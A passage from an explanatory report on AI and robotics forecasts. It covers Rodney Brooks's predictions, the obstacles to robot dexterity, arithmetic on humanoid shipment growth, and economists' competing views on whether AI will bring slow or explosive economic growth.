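| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2035 | Open |

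Brooks did much better than the executives. His clearest miss is the driverless taxi service in the first row. He admits that Waymo has offered something that looks and feels like one since 2024, eight years before his date, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars. His objection is reasonable if the question is what the machine can do alone, and remote helpers do cost money. But a San Francisco taxi driver who relied on his forecast would have been badly misled, because they would have expected no such taxis there until 2032.

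He also scored himself generously on language models. They are the next big thing, but he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning.

Brooks's usual wording makes his record look better than it is. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. The executives named years by which things would happen, so delays proved them wrong, but delays mostly don't count against Brooks. In a field where almost everything takes longer than people expect, his kind of prediction will usually be right. He holds himself to a stricter standard when he names both ends of a range, as with robot hands, or concedes that he was too optimistic, as with electric cars.

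In mid-2026, 18 months before the deadline, Brooks declared his forecast about 50 cities correct. He expected Waymo to finish the year with 10 cities and didn't see how it could reach 50 in 2027. Waymo had 15 by October, so he had underestimated it again, but it would still have to more than triple that number in 14 months to reach 50 by the end of 2027.

### Why robots lag behind language models

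Driving is simple compared with housework. Brooks points out that a car has three controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, but most of these arms repeat movements an engineer has programmed. A general-purpose robot has to handle unfamiliar objects and places.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is new. Skills that people find effortless can therefore be extremely complicated.

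Talking is also effortless for people, yet computers have learned to do it, in large part because people had already put trillions of written words online. Nobody had recorded what their hands were doing. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that developers train language models on around 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The largest robot datasets it lists have about a million episodes, each a recording of a robot doing one task.

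If an episode lasts 20 seconds, a million of them come to about 5,600 hours, roughly as long as a toddler is awake in fifteen months. Companies have collected more for their own use. The startup Generalist AI said in late 2025 that it had 270,000 hours. But an hour of a robot folding the same towel 100 times has much less variety than an hour of a toddler's life.

Touch is even harder to record. The main evidence in Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* comes from the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, who filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After he numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and no robot hand has anything comparable.

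Reliability is another obstacle. If a job has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake only about 90% of the time. A chatbot's user can ask again after a bad answer, but a robot that drops a glass has to detect the mistake, stop, and deal with the broken pieces. Mistakes by a heavy robot can also hurt people. Industrial robots have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and could hit someone nearby.

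### How robots learn now

Most developers of general-purpose robots now start with an AI model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. This training lets it recognize a mug and associate mugs with coffee. They then train the model on recordings of robots at work, so that it turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" into joint movements. Because of its earlier training, it can sometimes handle a mug whose shape isn't in any of the recordings.

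The best recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. They show exactly which movements that robot has to make, but each hour of recording takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes people recording the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that such robots are accurate to between one and three centimeters, which is enough to fold towels but not to thread a needle.

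Video of people doing chores is a far cheaper source of training data. Figure, an American robot company, announced in 2025 that it would train its humanoids on first-person video, and Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. But video shows where the hands go, not how hard they press, and a robot's hand is not built like a person's.

In a simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practice at once and fall over without breaking anything. This has worked well for walking, because floors are easy to simulate. It works less well for handling objects, because software is poor at predicting how a sock bends or when a wet plate slips. The Stanford review concludes that simulations are useful only if developers check them against a lot of real data.

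Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus robots to produce training data by practicing a wide range of tasks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If 10,000 robots practiced 16 hours a day, they would produce 160,000 hours of data daily, nearly 30 times as much as in a million 20-second episodes. That would largely answer the complaint that there is too little data, but it wouldn't give the robots' hands the sense of touch they lack.

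### Two results from November 2026

On November 10 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. DeepMind called this a proof of concept. If a robot handles one part a minute, a 96% success rate means 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, and somebody has to be there to fix them. To fail only once per shift, it would need a 99.8% success rate. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the robot was as fast as a worker, what it cost per part, or how well it would do a different job.

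The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, a result that chance alone could move about ten points either way. Language models are built mainly for other purposes, so general ability seems to carry over to controlling a body. But simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones, and a robot that fails four times in ten is too unreliable for most practical work.

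One robot did well at a narrow job in a real place, and a model did moderately well at a wider range of jobs in simulation. Neither result shows that a robot can do many jobs reliably in the real world, which HLMI and full automation of labor require.

### Will humanoids learn dexterity?

Brooks thinks the robot companies are collecting the wrong data. The companies point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data beat methods that relied on human knowledge. Brooks replies that in all these cases engineers had first prepared the data, using what they knew about human hearing, sight and writing. Speech programs, for example, start from sound split into frequency bands rather than raw sound, which builds on work that telephone engineers did to squeeze more calls onto a wire. No such preparation exists for touch, because nobody has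 had a reason to record it and send it to someone else.

Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose each movement from their current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He therefore predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve a great deal before then. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

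There are several good replies. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though she had learned to handle matches with a full sense of touch, which a robot can't do. A robot that worked at a quarter of her normal speed, but for 24 hours a day instead of eight, would do three quarters as much as she does. For two decades, surgeons operated through robots that gave them almost no sense of touch, and learned to tie stitches by sight. More generally, if a person can do a chore by steering a robot from another room, the robot's body and cameras are good enough for that chore. It lacks only the control, which has improved faster than the other parts.

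These replies show that robots could do a lot of useful work without human-level dexterity, which Brooks doesn't really deny. His earlier company sold thousands of factory robots with one or two arms and simple grippers, and one of them ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down in 2025. He disputes the claim that a single human-shaped machine will soon do whatever a person can. He also sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for customers and investment.

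He expects "humanoid" to change its meaning, as "self-driving" did, until it includes machines on wheels with grippers or suction cups. This change has begun. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), an article on humanoid robot shipments, reports that robots from the Chinese company Galbot have moved from a trial to everyday use in pharmacies, and Galbot's best-known model has wheels.

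### Optimus and other forecasts

In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and that he hoped it would produce large numbers for other companies in 2026. Tesla started its production line in October 2026 and called the results its first production-quality robots. It has not published a price or the number built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

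Musk now aims for Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is more than the roughly 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the entire third quarter of 2026.

On the same call with investors, though, he was unusually cautious. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he expects deliveries to other companies only around the end of 2027 and no large-scale sales that year. He said the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life all still needed improvement. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and production can go only as fast as the slowest supplier. Tesla's managers called the hands the hardest part of the hardware, which is close to what Brooks had said.

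Independent forecasters are divided. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* asks how US employment in manual jobs such as loading and moving will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. Nathan Metzger, one of the site's professional forecasters, thinks it is nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use a lot of power, but he sees almost unlimited potential once they mature. Even in LEAP's slowest scenario for 2030, robots load dishwashers in some homes. Brooks expects that no robot able to find its way around nearly all American homes will be on sale before 2030, at any price, which could be true even if LEAP's scenario is right, because some homes are much tidier than others.

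Market researchers, unlike the company heads, have been too cautious. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast 38,000 shipments for 2030. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025, and Vedomosti reports over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Omdia has since raised its forecast to nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* reports that IDC, a rival firm, recently raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, to over 750,000.

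The analysts were forecasting sales, however, not usefulness. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* lists the main uses as entertainment, research, data collection, guiding visitors, manufacturing and warehousing. Theme parks, shops and universities are still among the main customers, and Vedomosti describes factory and warehouse use as mostly experimental. According to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, Chinese companies make more than 95% of the robots, and 78% of them stay in China, where some go to government "robot schools" that train AI. Robots that laboratories buy to teach other robots may matter later, but they don't replace workers now.

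Price is no longer the main obstacle. Yeniçağ gives an average price of $29,600 for a humanoid robot, down from $37,000. If a humanoid lasted as long as the robot Brooks mentions, its purchase price would work out to about 84 cents per hour of work, but nobody has shown that a walking humanoid can last that long.

### How long until ten million a year?

Ten million humanoids a year would be nearly 20 times the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide now install annually. Estimating when that might happen requires a starting figure, and current counts differ. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, another of over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Vedomosti's figures imply about 55,000 for the whole year if the last quarter is like the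 third.

From 55,000 to ten million is a factor of 182, and log₂ 182 is about 7.5. Shipments therefore have to double seven and a half times:

| Time per doubling | Time needed | Ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Under 4 years | 2030 |
| 1 year | 7.5 years | 2034 |
| 2 years | 15 years | 2041 |

The starting figure has little effect on the date, and the growth rate matters much more. If shipments in 2026 were really 80,000, or only 40,000, the date would move by about half a doubling, which is six months if shipments double every year and a year if they double every two years.

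Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four times as high as a year earlier, or a doubling every six months. Tiny industries often grow that fast, but the pace is hard to sustain once they are large. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that shipments will double roughly every year from now on, and Omdia's for 2035 implies a doubling every 1.6 years.

For comparison, Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, doubling every 2.2 years. He failed to foresee that growth and considers it very fast for any complex technology. Consumer electronics can grow faster. Apple sold about 12 million iPhones in 2008 and 231 million in 2015, so sales doubled about every 1.6 years. But iPhones were useful as soon as people bought them, while most humanoids aren't useful yet. Unless they become useful enough for companies to order them by the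 thousand, demand from theme parks and laboratories will run out long before there are ten million robots.

The chief executive of one robot company has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That is about 13 million robots. Even if world shipments kept quadrupling every year, makers would ship fewer than 5 million from 2026 through 2029.

Another Metaculus forecaster, Yann Riviere, remarks that eliminating 7 million jobs would require an enormous number of robots. If each robot replaces one person, it would take 7 million, all of them in American laborers' and movers' jobs. The world will have made that many by about the end of 2032 if shipments double every year, or by about 2037 if they double every two years. A robot that works around the clock might replace three people, but with yearly doubling that brings the date forward by only about a year and a half.

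## Forecasts of the effect on the economy and society

Machines could match people at most work for years before anything unusual appeared in economic statistics. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about how long that delay would last and how much would change after it. If AI advances rapidly, some expect the US economy to grow by 3% or 4% a year, as it has in good decades. Others think growth of over 30% a year is possible, a rate no large country has ever sustained.

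### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy up to 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. Participants considered three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030, much like those in LEAP's first survey:

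- Slow: AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. No freelance programmer or paralegal can keep up with it, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

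An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but it didn't have to be in use yet. LEAP had asked what share of a panel would choose each scenario, whereas these participants gave the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice.

| Group (average) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
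| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists then forecast what would happen to the economy in each scenario, and what they expected overall. These are their median answers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of output, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth of output, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
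| Yearly growth of output per hour worked, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Yearly growth of output per hour worked, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI has been better than people at most mental and physical work for some fifteen years by the late 2040s, but the median economist expects annual growth of only 3.5% at that point. The US economy grew faster than that from 1951 to 1973. Karger and colleagues calculate that output in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, and that about 10 million fewer people would be in the labor force because of AI. Unemployment would hardly rise, partly because people who give up looking for work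 don't count as unemployed. The median household would earn about $100,000 a year in today's terms, up from about $81,000 in 2023, but the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth instead of 71%.

The economists most often said they expected so little because companies are slow to adopt new technology. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suspect that some economists kept their forecasts too close to the historical figures shown next to each survey question.

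The 39% chance of slow progress already looks too high, at least for work done on a computer. METR's longest 50% time horizon is now 27 hours, and the slow scenario requires AI to do only eight-hour freelance jobs by 2030, though freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. When LEAP's panel considered the same scenarios in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the chance given by the median economist in this study. But the two groups' growth forecasts were about the same.

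### If AI does advance rapidly

People who agree to assume rapid progress still disagree widely about its effects. These are the ranges that contain the middle half of each group's forecasts for growth in the late 2040s in the rapid scenario:

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|
| Economists | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.1% to 10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| Public | 3.1% to 7.0% |

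At 3.1% a year an economy doubles in 23 years, and at 10% in seven.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about how the economy would respond to AI, rather than about how fast AI will progress. Disagreement about the economy's response accounted for 16% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the pace of AI for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

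This result partly follows from how little growth the economists expect AI to add. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in its probability changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 3 points. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and the public disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Both findings can be right, because those two groups are much further apart on AI's abilities than the economists are from one another.

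In a small 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median AI forecaster gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress would become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Some of the gap may still have come from disagreement about AI's abilities, because the AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI would exist, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

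LEAP's experts, about a fifth of whom are economists, expect more growth than the economists in the Karger study do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. They also expect American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. But they expect people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now, regardless of how AI develops.

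### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP has also asked how important AI will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans.

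In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. They therefore saw about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture within 14 years. LEAP had asked the same question in summer 2025, and the average expected level rose among people who answered both times:

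| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Level 8 is compatible with the economists' modest growth forecasts. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at about the same rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. These technologies changed daily life enormously, but they replaced older sources of growth that were running out. It is harder to see how AI could matter as much as agriculture by 2040 if growth stayed at 2.5%.

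### The case for explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of the world economy by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. No group in the Karger study had a median forecast close to explosive growth. The argument for explosive growth assumes that AI can do nearly all the work people do, and it has three parts.

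For thousands of years, economic growth sped up because more food allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. This loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it because AI labor can be copied, so companies could add AI workers by buying more computers, even if the human population didn't grow.

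Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching the brain's computing power costs about $15,000. If an AI running on it could do an average American's job, the economy would grow by over 30% a year as long as people invested at least 20% of their income, even if technology never improved. That is an ordinary rate of saving. If the hardware cost $50,000 per AI worker, people would have to invest 46% for the same growth, which few countries have ever managed. The $15,000 estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and doesn't include the cost of a robot body.

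More labor also yields more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Good ideas get harder to find, so doubling research improves technology by only about 25%, going by American history. Suppose an economy doubles its machines, buildings and AI workers, including those that do research. The added inputs double output, and better technology raises it by another 25%, to 2.5 times what it was. The economy can then more than double its inputs again, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

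However, land, energy or minerals could run short. If twice as many machines and AI workers produced only 1.5 times as much, better technology would raise that to 1.9 times. That is less than double, so growth would slow. For growth to hold steady, they would have to produce 1.6 times as much before the gain from technology.

Once robots work in mines, factories and construction, they can build more robots, so the physical economy can copy itself too. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth* describes an estimate that the economy could double about once a year if labor were free, even under heavy regulation. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this loop will start more slowly than the one in AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training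 ends, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, and robot makers are still far from that scale.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and take regulation especially seriously. Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, but they would probably have to cooperate worldwide and for a long time, even though any country that stopped cooperating could become much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that people who point to bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow.

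All three parts of the argument depend on AI that can do physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that automating every remote job would raise output a lot but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs involve some physical work.

### The case for slow change

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It multiplies the share of tasks that AI will take over or assist with by the cost it saves on each:

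- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves about 27% of the labor cost of such a task, or 14.4% of its total cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, so AI would make the economy 0.66% more productive after ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

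Other economists have used the same method and reached much higher figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. Acemoglu took the 27% saving in labor cost from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people write documents or answer customers. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, companies used it for half of those, and it halved their labor cost, productivity would rise by about 8% in ten years.

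Acemoglu's formula also leaves out AI's effect on research, which is central to the case for explosive growth. Leaving it out is reasonable in a forecast of the next few years if AI has little effect on research in that time. That assumption now looks doubtful because AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, although a theorem about prime numbers doesn't lower the cost of producing anything.

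In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity but expect the change to take decades. Researchers can invent a new method in months, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and getting hospitals, banks and courts to reorganize around it takes longest. People also have good reason to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Many American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it.

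Electricity is the standard example of such a delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Most owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been, and saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put the factory on a single floor with better light. By 1920 electricity supplied about half of factory power, and productivity in manufacturing rose quickly over the following decade.

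AI doesn't need new wiring, and it reached hundreds of millions of people within three years of ChatGPT's release. It might also make its own adoption easier by rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. New companies could organize themselves around AI from the start and drive out slower ones. These are good reasons to expect it to take less than 40 years. But new factories could also have started out electric in 1900, and most didn't, because nobody had yet worked out how best to design an electric factory. Using a chatbot to write emails faster is a bit like replacing a steam engine with an electric motor without redesigning the factory.

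### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose an architect needs 100 days to get a house ready for construction, and 60 of them go into drawings, calculations and paperwork. If an AI did all of that instantly, the remaining work would still take 40 days, so the architect would work only 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI better at those tasks wouldn't help any further. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

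The remaining 40 days would have to be shortened in other ways. Perhaps 20 are spent surveying the site and testing the soil, which a good enough robot could do. Another ten are spent waiting for a permit, and only the city can shorten that wait, for example by letting software check the plans. The last ten are spent in meetings with the clients, who would have to be willing to let an AI decide for them or to buy a standard design.

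| What AI and robots can do | Days left | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Desk work | 40 | 2.5 |
| Also site work | 20 | 5 |
| Also the permit | 10 | 10 |
| All but one day of meetings | 1 | 100 |

If an architect's job takes 100 days and automation removes one day each year, the architect's speed will rise by 1% in the first year, by about 2.5% when 40 days are left, and by 11% when ten are left. Getting from ten days to one makes the architect ten times as fast, the same gain as getting from 100 days to ten. Bottlenecks can therefore keep growth low for a long time without preventing an explosion at the end.

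Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links". If a share *s* of the economy becomes infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity σ measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With *s* at 60% and σ at 0.5, the result is again 2.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives 1.5. If AI did all desk work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. With a σ of 0.75, it would more than triple. The formula also leaves out anything former desk workers would produce in other jobs, which would make the gain larger.

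In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which let AI automate research as well, the results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the rate typical of American business, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if past growth had simply continued. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that the model stops working. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth stays finite and eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

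Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to these bottlenecks. The camps agree on more than it seems. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything, and Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect explosive growth if AI can do only part of the work. The camps disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks and whether any tasks will always need people.

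*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labor stays necessary if machines can never do some essential physical task, or if doing it takes more computing power than the economy can spare. The first condition is a strong assumption, since robots are slowly getting better at most things people do with their hands. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. People may want a person to do this work even if a robot could. An economy could become very rich without adding kindergartens, but a growing share of its spending would go to such services, which would hold down measured growth.

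Bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise output, but they don't limit the harm it can do in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the failure of a single essential part can make a whole system fail. An AI that is superhuman only at programming would raise output a little, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### The US economy in late 2026

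AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in December. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported by *Fortune*. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Some economists suspect that companies blame AI to hide bad management, according to *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026). But the count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

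Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, as it should have been if AI were replacing young workers. Something else, such as high interest rates, may have caused part of the decline.

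Many people use AI at work, but few use it daily. Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune* in December show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey found in August that 37% of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

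At this level of use, AI is unlikely to have a clear effect on productivity. People did about 5.7% of their work with AI's help at the end of 2025, according to Todd. If AI saved them a quarter of the time on that work, the economy would be about 1.4% more productive, which is roughly half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT came out. That would be substantial, close to the gain economists credit to computers in the late 1990s. But productivity growth often changes by more than half a point from year to year for other reasons, so a real gain from AI could be impossible to identify.

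Output figures can also overstate or understate AI's benefits. Building data centers adds to output and employment even if the AI inside them is useless, and Goldman estimates that this construction has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend. A free chatbot adds almost nothing to measured output, however useful it is. LEAP's experts guess that the average American user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, though a few very heavy users raise that average.

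The present data count against the expectation that millions of people would have lost their jobs by now, but they can't show whether change will be slow or explosive. If AI did 1% of all work by itself in 2025, its share in 2026 would be 2% whether it doubles every year or grows by one percentage point a year. Doubling would then take it to 4% in 2027 and 32% in 2030, while the slower growth would take it to 3% and 6%. Productivity growth would be one of the better ways to tell these paths apart. The median economist in the Karger study expects productivity to grow by 3.2% a year in the late 2020s if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 1.9% in the first half of the decade.
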